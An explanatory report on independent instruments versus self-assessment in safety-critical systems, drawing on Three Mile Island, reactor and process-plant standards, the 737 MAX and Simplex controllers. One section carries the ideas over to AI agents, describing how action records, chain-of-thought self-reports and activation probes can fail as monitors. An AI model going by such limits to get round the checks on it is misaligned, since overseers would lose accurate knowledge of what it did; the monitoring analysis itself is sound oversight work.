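# Independent instruments and self-assessment in monitoring safety-critical automated systems

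## What a monitor measures, and the valve light at Three Mile Island

A safety-critical automated system mostly runs itself, and its failure can kill people or do serious damage. Examples include reactors, airliners, chemical plants, railway signalling and now some work done by artificial intelligence (AI). The people who supervise such a system rarely see its condition directly, so they depend on readings. Some readings come from independent instruments, which measure the system without relying on its own reports. Others are self-assessments, which the system or its operator produces. High-hazard industries have rules about when self-assessment is enough, how separate an instrument has to be, and how to establish that the instrument works.

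In this report, the *monitored system* is the thing under observation, whether it is a plant, a vehicle, a human operator or an AI. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the monitored system was a valve, and one indicator light was part of the problem.

### The valve and the light

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps pushed water through the core at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling. A large tank called the pressurizer, with water in the bottom and steam above, held that pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened to let off steam when the pressure climbed too high. Operators could close a backup, the block valve, between the tank and the relief valve if the relief valve stuck open.

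The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident almost second by second. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, the pressure reached 2,255 psi, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and fission ended. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed. The power to the valve and the light on the panel both went off, but the valve stayed open.

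The valve was pilot-operated, meaning that electric power moved a small pilot valve, which let the system's own pressure move the main valve. The light responded only to the electric power, so a jam anywhere in the mechanism left it unchanged. The operators saw that the light was out and assumed the valve was shut.

The light was a response to an earlier incident. On 29 March 1978, 364 days before the accident, the same valve opened when it should not have. During a test of the plant's electrical supplies, a module failed, fuses blew, and a bus (a shared power line) feeding control equipment lost power. According to *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, a case record from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the operators did not realize the valve was open because they had no indication of its position. Power returned after four minutes and the valve closed. An NRC memorandum, *Three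 Mile Island 2, Pressurizer Relief Valve Control System*, attributed the opening to lost power at the valve's bistable, the on-off switch in its control circuit, and requested a quick review of whether such a valve should open when its control power fails.

The plant installed its indicator light after that incident. A light showing whether the valve was receiving power would probably have exposed the 1978 fault, in which the electrical command was wrong and the valve followed it. It did not help a year later, when the command was right but the valve jammed. The President's Commission counted nine earlier cases of relief valves sticking open at plants with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied this one, and found that the company had not told its customers.

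### What the other instruments showed

The plant had instruments at nearly every place the steam and water went after leaving through the valve. The table gives the main readings from roughly the first hour, as the President's Commission reported them.

| Time | Reading | What it pointed to | What the crew made of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First minutes | Reactor pressure falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose | Loss of coolant, with steam forming in the reactor | The system had too much water |
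| First two hours | Discharge pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F | Steam passing through the valve | An old leak, and heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | High-water alarm in the sump of the containment building | A leak or break | Water of unknown origin; they later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | Neutron count in the core above normal | Steam bubbles pushing water away from the fuel | They did not recognize it |
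| About 4:20 | Temperature and pressure rising in the containment building | Steam escaping into the building | They turned on coolers and fans |
| After 5:00 | Reactor coolant pumps shaking violently | Pumps moving steam as well as water | They shut the pumps down to protect them |

Each reading in the table had an innocent explanation at the time, and some were quite good. The discharge pipe is the clearest case. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But either the relief valve or another valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had stood well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the President's Commission that logs showed about 198°F, and that he could remember readings a little over 200°F. So he could learn little from a hot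 pipe. He also expected the pipe to take some time to cool after the valve had opened.

The level gauge did more harm than the pipe thermometer. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started sending about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. When they saw the level climbing, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within six minutes of the start of the accident, water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam bubbles pushed still more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge measured the level in the pressurizer well enough, but the operators wrongly inferred from it that the reactor was full too.

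The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed the other signs. But it also found that, even with the stuck valve, the core would have escaped damage if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. It put heavy weight on poor training and confusing procedures. The light was one of several causes, and perhaps not the largest.

The control room made accurate readings hard to find. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales. The crew also missed two other lights, which correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Nobody knows why the crew missed the other, and eight minutes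 went by before an operator found the closed valves.

The crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., after coolant had been escaping through the relief valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then more than a third of the reactor's cooling water had escaped through the relief valve and a drain line. It isn't clear whose idea it was to close the block valve. A Babcock & Wilcox representative recalled asking about it in a conference call shortly after six. Edward Frederick, one of the control room operators, said in one account that a supervisor from the incoming shift suggested it, and in another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. At the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open, with the same pattern of rising level and falling pressure. The crew there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, the reactor was at only 9 percent power, and there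 were no serious consequences.

### Commanded, reported and actual state

Three terms make the confusion easier to describe. The *commanded state* is the condition that a system was told to take. For the relief valve, this was "closed" from the thirteenth second. The *actual state*, the condition the system is in, was "open". The *reported state*, the condition a reader would take from the display, was "closed". The reported state necessarily matched the commanded state all morning, because the display drew on the command.

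Engineers can find this kind of fault before an accident by tracing the chain of causes from the quantity someone needs to know to the reading, and checking at each link what could break without changing the reading. For the discharge pipe, an open valve lets steam flow, the steam heats the metal, and a sensor measures the metal's temperature and sends it to a display. This chain has weak points, since a leak also heats the metal and a sensor can fail, but it begins at the valve. The light had no such chain. Electric power drove both the valve and the light, and nothing ran from the valve to the light. The light therefore matched the valve's position only when the valve responded correctly to the power, and operators needed a monitor for the cases when it did not.

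Probability theory gives the same answer. A reading should change the odds of a fault by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that reading if the fault is present divided by the chance of it if the fault is absent:

odds of a stuck valve after the reading = odds before × P(light out, if stuck open) ÷ P(light out, if shut)

With the power off, the light would be out whether the valve had closed or stuck open. Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the odds barely change. An operator who knew about the nine earlier failures should have been about as worried after looking at the light as before. The light did indicate the command, since a lit lamp at that moment would have meant that the power was still on. The pipe thermometer had a ratio above 1, but weeks of leakage had lowered it because the pipe now ran hot even with the valve shut.

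### Four kinds of evidence

Where a reading comes from and how directly it bears on the question are separate matters, and people often run them together.

A *self-report* is a statement about a system's condition or actions that the system or its operator produces. The valve light was a self-report because it displayed the control circuit's own signal. Statements from people are self-reports too. Zewe remembered discharge-pipe readings of about 230°F, while the recorded data went up to 285°F. Around 11:00 a.m., the utility assured the mayor of nearby Middletown by phone that no radioactive particles had escaped. The mayor told the President's Commission that he heard the opposite on his car radio about twenty seconds after the call, and that the utility's representative called back at four to correct himself. Neither error requires dishonesty, since people misremember and a head office passes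 on what it has heard.

A *self-test*, or built-in diagnostic, is a check that a device runs on its own components. The simplest version is a button that lights every lamp on a panel at once. It reveals dead bulbs, probably as soon as any outside sensor would. The relief-valve light would have passed this test at any time that morning, because its bulb and wiring were fine.

An *indirect measurement* measures one quantity to infer another. Most measurement is indirect to some degree. The inference is valid only under certain conditions, which stopped holding during the accident. Pressurizer level was a fair guide to how much water was in the reactor until the water began to boil.

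An *independent instrument* is a measuring device whose reading does not pass through the monitored system's control or reporting path. The pipe thermometer, the sump alarm and the neutron detectors all qualify, though each measured valve position only indirectly. Independence keeps a fault in the valve's controls from corrupting the reading, but the reading can still be wrong, and people can still disbelieve it. An air sample from the town of Goldsboro that morning showed radioactive iodine, but a more sensitive analysis later found none. In the early afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, and a strip chart correctly recorded a pressure jump of 28 psi. The supervisor who examined the chart within a minute or two told the President's Commission that the staff had dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction. Nobody understood what it meant until late the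 next day.

### Direct indication

The regulator's first remedy, which needed no new hardware, came seventeen days after the accident. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) told plant owners to write procedures that named the readings by which operators could recognize an open relief valve, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe or the pressure in the tank it emptied into. The procedures also had to direct operators to close the block valve by hand. In effect, plant owners would work out in advance which readings indicated an open valve, so that operators would not have to do so during an accident.

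One of the short-term recommendations from an NRC task force on the lessons of the accident was to indicate the position of relief and safety valves directly. A plant could do this with a reliable sensor of either valve position or flow. The recommendation became item II.D.3 of the NRC's action plan, which called for position indication in the control room. The NRC clarified the item in NUREG-0737 and issued requirements, according to its *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

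Many utilities chose acoustic sensors to detect whether a relief valve was open. Hartman (1980), in *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position*, tested such sensors for the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, which had been studying them as a maintenance aid before the accident. His team attached vibration sensors to valves or their discharge pipes and recorded six types of valve opening and closing, including an Electromatic, the type at Three Mile Island. They also recorded the background noise of working plants. Steam rushing through an open valve produced a signal 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the background with the valve shut. In one plant test, the sensors immediately showed that a valve had not closed fully.

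This arrangement does well on the tracing test. Steam flow makes the pipe vibrate, a crystal turns the vibration into voltage, and an amplifier sends the signal to a meter. The valve's control circuit is not part of this chain. The sensor measures flow, so it would give no signal if the relief valve were open behind a closed block valve, but flow is what matters for keeping water on the core. A loose clamp or a dead amplifier would also give the same reading as a closed valve, so testing is needed to find these silent failures.

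Other requirements dealt with the readings that had run off their scales or gone unnoticed. In NUREG-0737 the NRC required a continuous display of the water level in the containment building, with a narrow-range instrument covering the sump from bottom to top and a wide-range instrument. Regulatory Guide 1.97 sets out more generally which instruments operators need during an accident. The NRC says operators have to know how the safety systems are working to decide how to use them, and need early warning of a release of radioactive material in time to act to protect the public.

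One utility, the Supply System, called the guide's design criteria vague and incomplete. It also pointed out that most of a position-indicating system sits in heat and radiation that can alter its behaviour over time, so plants must be able to check, test and recalibrate it. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) asked the NRC to ease the requirement for boiling-water reactors, after reviewing the benefit of a separate position indicator. Whether an independent instrument is worth buying and maintaining depends on what else in the plant would reveal the same fault.

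### The same terms for AI agents

The same vocabulary applies to AI, with four more terms. A *language model* is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. The model acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as run a program or send a message. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the result as text. An *action record* is a log of those calls and their results, written by software outside the model.

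Suppose someone asks an agent to delete a customer's old files from a database. The request sets the commanded state, the agent's closing message that the files are gone gives the reported state, and the contents of the database are the actual state. An action record that kept only the request would have the same limitation as the valve light, because it would look the same if the deletion had failed. A record that also keeps the database's reply provides more evidence, but only of what the database checked before replying. A separate query that the agent neither writes nor relays measures the actual state.

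An agent's internal states are harder to measure. Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the *chain of thought*. A model can also produce an *introspective report*, a statement about its own internal state. Both are self-reports, though they may contain information that no outside instrument can supply. Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes words. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads some property from those numbers, such as whether the model represents a sentence as true or false. A probe does not rely on what the model writes, and in that respect it resembles a sensor clamped to the discharge pipe. But its measurement is indirect, because it is trained on labelled examples and detects whatever pattern correlated with the labels. It can therefore mislead in the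 way the pressurizer gauge did, by measuring one quantity accurately after that quantity has stopped tracking the quantity of interest.

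## Separating protection from control

Operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret the instrument readings and act on them. Some hazards develop too fast for that, so high-hazard plants also have equipment that responds to readings automatically. The *control system* runs the process, holding temperature, pressure and flow near their targets. The *protection system* detects a hazardous condition and brings the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. It is idle most of the time. At Three Mile Island, this system dropped the control rods.

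Engineers separate the protection system from the control system because the control system can itself cause the hazard. Suppose a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading and the controller responds by raising the pressure. If the protection system uses the same sensor, it never shuts the plant down, so a single fault both starts the accident and disables the protection against it.

### Kinds of independence

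NRC review guidance from 2007 covers three kinds of independence between a reactor's safety systems and its other systems. *Physical independence* comes from distance and barriers, so that one fire or burst pipe cannot reach both. *Electrical independence* comes from separate power supplies, with isolation devices wherever a signal passes between the systems, so that a short circuit on one side cannot spread to the other. *Communications independence* means that bad data or a software fault in one computer cannot stop the other from working.

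A protection system has *functional independence* if it can do its job whatever the control system does, without needing a reading, a permission or a calculation from that system. This is harder to spot on a drawing than physical separation. Two systems in separate rooms on separate power supplies still lack it if the protection computer gets its pressure reading from the control computer.

This applies at each link in the protective chain. A sensor measures the process, logic compares the reading with a limit, and a *final element*, such as a fuel valve or a circuit breaker, acts. A furnace might have one thermometer and computer for control and another pair for shutdown, with both computers operating the same fuel valve. If that valve jams open, the controller can no longer regulate the temperature and the shutdown system cannot stop the fuel.

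Designers often separate some parts of the signal path and share others. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) includes a rule for reactors that fail to shut down when an expected upset requires it. Plants must have backup equipment that is independent of the main shutdown system from the sensor's output to the final element, so the backup can use the same sensors. In Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering reactors, the independent path must extend to cutting power to the control rods.

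### When a shared sensor is allowed

The main US rule on control and protection is Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria, the basic design requirements in the reactor regulations. It requires only enough separation that, if any one control component fails, or any one protection component that both systems use, the remaining equipment still meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Under Criterion 21, those requirements include surviving any single failure. So a plant may share a sensor between the two systems if it can lose that sensor, have another failure, and still shut down.

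Sharing a sensor between control and protection can require an extra channel. For example, suppose three channels measure reactor pressure, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two read high. The control system takes its pressure reading from the first channel. If that channel sticks low, the controller drives the pressure up, and only the other two channels can detect the rise. If one of those is also faulty, the last cannot trigger a shutdown alone. A fourth channel would leave two working, which is enough to trigger one. Taking a channel out of service for maintenance removes this margin, unless the crew leaves the channel in its tripped state, which counts as one of the two high readings needed for a shutdown.

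The NRC lists two previously accepted approaches to the simple failure of a shared sensing channel. One is the extra channel, which keeps the protection intact after the controller goes wrong. The other makes the controller less likely to go wrong by checking the channels against each other to select a valid input. For example, a controller that uses the middle of three readings will ignore one that sticks low.

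IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers events that may cause several failures at once, which are harder to handle than the failure of one sensor. In the corrected decision chart (IEEE, 1995), the designer postulates a credible event and checks whether it makes a non-safety system act. The requirement applies if that action creates a need for protection and the same event can also disable the channels meant to provide it. The designer must then add channels that the event cannot disable, perhaps measuring another variable, or other equipment that detects the event and limits its consequences. For example, if a leak occurs in a pressure-sensing pipe that serves the controller and several protection channels, an extra pressure channel on the same pipe would fail too, but a temperature channel might still work.

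Under IEEE 603, safety systems should also use direct measurements where practical. For example, the NRC says protection against loss of flow would normally use a flow sensor. A design may use pump speed or pressure instead, but the plant owner has to verify that the substitute represents flow in every event the system must handle. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island would have failed that check as a substitute for measuring the amount of water in the reactor.

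Refineries and chemical works follow a different standard, IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls the protection system a safety instrumented system and requires enough separation from the control system to preserve its integrity. The standard restricts the use of one device for both protection and control when the device's failure would upset the process and require a shutdown. Plant owners may still share such a device if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, but the analysis is reliable only if it accounts properly for the shared parts. Under the nuclear rules, the test is instead which channels would survive a failure.

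### Multiplying layers of protection

Process plants usually estimate risk with a *layers of protection analysis*. The analyst picks one accident scenario and estimates how often the event that starts it occurs. Each safeguard that could stop the accident counts as a layer, with some probability of failing when needed. The analyst multiplies these numbers to get an accident frequency and compares it with what the company or regulator will tolerate.

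Suppose cooling fails in a chemical reactor about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. One layer shuts off the feed when the pressure rises, and another opens a vent. Each fails once in 100 demands:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or 10⁻⁵

That is one accident in 100,000 years, and nobody has 100,000 years of operating experience to check it against. The answer depends on the multiplication being valid. Written out in full, the calculation is:

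accident frequency = frequency of starting event × P(first layer fails, given the event) × P(second layer fails, given the event and the first failure)

If two layers each have a 0.01 probability of failing on demand, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 only if failure of the first makes failure of the second no more likely. A shared sensor breaks that condition. Suppose half of each layer's failures come from its pressure sensor, which therefore has a 0.005 probability of failing on demand. If both layers use the same sensor, they fail together whenever it fails, so the probability of losing both is about 0.005 rather than 0.0001.

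The risk rises further if the sensor also feeds the controller. Suppose a tenth of the upsets, 0.01 a year, happen because this sensor has stuck low and the controller has responded. In those cases, the fault that caused the upset has also disabled both layers.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Accidents per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate sensors | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| One sensor for both layers | 0.1 × 0.005, plus a negligible amount | about 0.0005 |
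| The same sensor also feeds the controller and causes a tenth of upsets | 0.01 × 1, plus 0.09 × 0.005 | about 0.01 |

The third arrangement is about a thousand times worse than the first, though an analyst who multiplied the layers would give both the same score. The numbers are invented, and a real plant might have a more reliable sensor, but the order of the three rows does not depend on them. Sharing a sensor between two layers removes most of the benefit of the second, and sharing it with the controller as well can remove the benefit of both.

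IEC 61511 also limits how much credit an analyst may give the control system as a layer. The engineer Ed Marszal explains these limits in a podcast episode from the process-safety consultancy Kenexis. An analyst may assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, and may count it no more than twice in one scenario. If the vent in the example ran on the control system, the analyst would have to use 0.1 for it instead of 0.01, and the estimate would rise to 10⁻⁴ a year. Marszal also warns that adding a second machine on hot standby does not give a control computer the kind of redundancy needed here. The standby helps if the first machine's hardware fails, but a bad input or a programming error could defeat both.

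### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both were Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On each, one faulty sensor triggered an automatic function and also confused the pilots who were supposed to protect the aircraft against it.

The sensor measured *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a small vane on each side of its nose. Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. The aircraft had two flight control computers, which alternated from flight to flight, and MCAS used only the vane on the active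 computer's side.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before the crash. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report on the second accident, also from 2019, gave a left reading of about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor read about 15.

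A good instrument was therefore on board each time, measuring the same quantity a few feet away. MCAS did not compare the two readings before acting. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the vanes, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked. The alert would only have informed the pilots, and MCAS would still have pushed the nose down.

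The Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the crash. They also found that, during certification, Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category that did not require the design to withstand a single sensor failure. The rating assumed that pilots would promptly recognize and counter the problem, which made them the second layer in a layers analysis.

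But the crew's information depended partly on the same vane. The false angle set off the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings on his side. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted tail movement in a simulator without reproducing these other alerts. The assessment had in effect wrongly treated the crew's failure as independent of the sensor's. The sensor's failure did not make the crew's failure certain, however. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same bad sensor, the crew switched off the tail motor and landed safely.

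The US Federal Aviation Administration described the redesign in its 2020 *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. MCAS now takes readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than a set amount, which Boeing has given as 5.5 degrees, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it cannot move the tail so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. The two flight control computers also check each other's commands to the tail, and the disagreement alert works on every aircraft.

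Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes can show that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it, so the software can switch it off whenever the vanes disagree. A function that has to keep working needs a third source of information. The NRC raises the same problem for control rooms. If operators have only two readouts of a quantity, the plant owner has to explain what will keep them from doing the wrong thing when the readouts differ.

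MCAS was a control function, so reactor-style rules on protection systems would not have covered it. A function that can act repeatedly on one reading needs much stronger evidence for that reading than a function the crew can easily overpower. The redesign improved the evidence and reduced MCAS's authority.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A shutdown system suits a plant with an obvious safe state. A vehicle also needs steering and braking until it reaches one, and its best controller may be too complex to verify fully. Lui Sha proposed the *Simplex architecture* for this problem. It pairs the complex controller with one simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the system's condition, and the simple controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region.

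The safety layer has to take over early enough for its action to work. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore require the system to start within a set of states where the safety layer always has a safe action available that keeps the system in that set. For a car, the set includes only states in which the car is moving slowly enough to stop before reaching any obstacle it might detect.

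An earlier design by several of the same researchers, Perception Simplex, applies the idea to driverless cars. Machine-learning (ML) software, trained on examples, drives the car. A separate safety layer uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a geometric method to look for obstacles. The method is certain to detect an object at distance *x* if the object's height *y* satisfies

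*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Farther objects have to be taller, and this sets the highest speed at which the car can be sure of stopping in time. If the ML software misses an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. Information flows only one way, since the safety layer checks the driving software and uses none of its conclusions.

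The car can be overcautious because the safety layer cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake hard for one beside the road. Bansal and colleagues propose letting information flow both ways between the safety layer and the driving software. In one direction, the safety layer passes its constraints to the driving software, which then produces a new plan. The safety layer checks that plan and brakes if it fails. This link is easy to defend because the safety layer checks every command before it reaches the wheels.

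Letting the safety layer use output from the ML software is controversial. The safety layer takes lane positions from that software so that it can brake hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and just release the throttle for those in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues write that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using ML output that nobody can verify. They argue that an exception is safe under one condition, which they define with a diagram of the software in which arrows show how faults can spread. No chain of arrows, in either direction, may connect the ML function that the safety layer uses with the ML function that it checks, which here is the obstacle detector.

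The condition rules out two kinds of link. A stage that feeds the obstacle detector, such as early image processing, could corrupt the detector and its checker together. A function that uses the detector's output would create a loop, which the model cannot handle.

The effect on risk depends on three probabilities: the chance *f*₁ that a lane fault leads to a dangerous driving command, the chance *f*₂ that an obstacle-detection fault does, and the chance *f*₃ that a lane fault misleads the safety layer.

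| Fault in the ML software | No safety layer | One-way Simplex | Safety layer uses lane data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanes only | *f*₁ | *f*₁ | *f*₁ |
| Obstacle detection only | *f*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | *f*₁ | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ |

The new link adds risk only when both functions fail, and never enough to make the car less safe than one with no safety layer. If all three probabilities were 0.5, the bottom row would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.625. Bansal and colleagues treat a double failure as outside either design's guarantee.

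How reassuring this is depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, which the independence condition does not determine. The condition rules out a path from one function to the other but allows them to share a source. Both functions use the same sensor inputs, so a dazzled camera could disrupt both. Yet the proof assumes they are independent, and the tests assume that no sensor fails. A shared sensor creates the same gap in a layers analysis. The lane data and obstacle detections also come from the same ML driving model, which is another reason to measure joint failures before relying on the link.

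Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in small simulations with stationary obstacles. They ran each setup ten times, replaying driving commands from an empty road so that the ML software behaved as if it had missed the obstacle. With an obstacle in the lane, the ML software alone crashed every time, and neither safety design crashed. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, none of the setups crashed, but the one-way design finished the route in only one run out of ten, compared with seven for the version with lane data. In a separate simulator, the link that requests a new plan let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The researchers did not test both links in one vehicle.

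### The case against strict separation

Completing only one route in ten is an extreme example of how a separate safety layer with little information can reduce performance. In ordinary plants, separate systems need more sensors, cabling and power supplies, all of which people have to test and repair. The extra equipment also creates more chances to wire something wrongly or leave it switched off after a test.

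False shutdowns are a more serious objection, since they can be dangerous. A shutdown puts a plant through large changes in temperature and pressure, and restarting it is often riskier than steady running. If either of two channels can stop a plant, it will have roughly twice as many false shutdowns as with one. Designers usually respond with voting. For example, adding a third channel and requiring two of the three to agree cuts false shutdowns sharply.

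The NRC tells reviewers that the pressure setting for sealing the containment building should be low enough to act in time, but far enough above normal pressure that instrument drift does not trigger sealing. For the same reason, the safe response to a fault varies by function. The NRC expects a reactor's shutdown functions to fail in the tripped state, while many of the functions that start emergency equipment should leave the equipment as it was.

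Separation can also discard diagnostic information. A control sensor is used every day, so operators soon notice if it sticks. A protection sensor may sit for months at a steady reading that would look the same if it had frozen. Comparing the two sensors would reveal the fault, but a rule against all data exchange would prevent that comparison.

The reply to this last objection is fairly convincing. The protection system can send its readings through an isolation device to a display or to the control system, with no path back, so comparison does not require it to depend on anything. The NRC describes cross-checking between redundant channels as the most common way to verify that sensors work. Its draft voluntary guidance, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), recommends keeping the whole chain of signal processing, from sensor input to final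 action, independent of other systems. It also mentions one-way data hardware as an acceptable way to block unauthorized electronic access.

Separation also allows one system to back up the other. If a software flaw could disable a digital protection system, the NRC allows a non-safety system of sufficient quality to serve as the backup, as long as the same flaw is unlikely to affect it. A control system closely integrated with the protection system would be very unlikely to meet that condition.

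The objection about cost is harder to answer in general because it depends on how much harm a failure could do. NRC guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities starts from the principle that most can keep risk acceptably low without separating the protection system from other systems, so their control and shutdown functions can share a console. At a large power reactor or a chemical works near a town, an extra sensor costs little compared with an accident, particularly if the protection system would otherwise share a sensor with the controller.

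According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a 553-page proposal on 1 July 2026 to revise several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains Criterion 24. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of the year. Criterion 24 was still in the regulations on 26 August, when CustomsMobile, a site that reposts federal regulations, last checked for updates.

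## How reliable instruments and self-tests are

A protection system can be completely separate from the control system and still not work. For example, plants clamped acoustic sensors to their relief valves after Three Mile Island, but a dead amplifier in one of these sensors gives the same reading as a closed valve. Such a failure can last for months because the instrument isn't needed until something goes wrong. Engineers therefore calculate how likely an instrument is to be out of order when a plant needs it. The result depends mostly on how often the instrument fails without anyone noticing and how long each failure lasts.

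### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected failures

In a channel that shuts a plant down when the pressure gets too high, a *safe* failure causes an unnecessary shutdown, while a *dangerous* failure stops the channel from acting in an emergency. Either kind is *detected* if a self-test or an alarm reveals it promptly, and *undetected* if it stays hidden until someone tests the channel or an emergency occurs.

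| | Detected | Undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | A wire breaks, and the channel trips and reports the fault | The trip setting drifts down, so the channel would act too early |
| Dangerous | The sensor's signal leaves its possible range, and the electronics raise a fault alarm | The sensor freezes at normal pressure, or the shutdown valve seizes open |

The same sensor fault can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. A sensor stuck at a high reading trips a high-pressure shutdown immediately but disables a low-pressure one. A sensor frozen at a normal reading disables both while appearing to work.

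A periodic *proof test* is needed to find dangerous failures that an instrument's self-tests miss. Ideally, the tester raises the actual pressure at the sensor and watches whether the valve itself closes.

### The probability of failure on demand

Suppose undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a proof test at time zero shows that the channel works. The probability that it has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* as long as λ*t* is small. So the probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero, just after one test, to λ*T* just before the next test, *T* hours later. An emergency could come at any point in between. The average over the interval is

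PFD = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

where PFD stands for the average *probability of failure on demand*. Put another way, a failure happens on average halfway through the interval, so it leaves the plant unprotected for about *T*/2 hours.

Take λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years of service. With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours:

PFD = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

With yearly testing, the channel would miss about one emergency in 114. If the plant tests it only every ten years, the same hardware would miss about one in 11 (0.088). The straight-line approximation slightly overestimates the probability over so long an interval, and the exact figure is 0.083. These figures are averages over the time between tests. On the day before a yearly test, the probability of a miss is about 0.0175, twice the yearly average.

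IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process industry's IEC 61511, sorts protective functions into four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the bands are:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
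| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The channel meets level 2 if it is tested every year but only level 1 if it is tested every ten years, so a plant can lose a level just by postponing tests. The level applies to the whole function, not just the sensor. If the shutdown valve has the same failure rate as the sensor, their combined probability of failure on demand is about 0.0175 even with yearly tests, which puts the function at level 1.

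To qualify for a level, a system must meet the standard's minimum requirements for redundancy and for the quality of the design process as well as the numerical target, because λ covers random failures but not design mistakes. λ is also an estimate, usually based on similar devices used elsewhere, where the fluid may have been cleaner or the maintenance better.

### What self-tests add and what they miss

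A self-test runs continuously and can check parts that nobody could check from outside the device, such as individual memory cells. Its *diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures, by rate, that it detects. With 90% coverage, only a tenth of the 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour go undetected, and the figure for yearly testing falls from 0.0088 to 0.00088. Without the self-test, the plant would have to run a proof test about every five weeks to get the same improvement.

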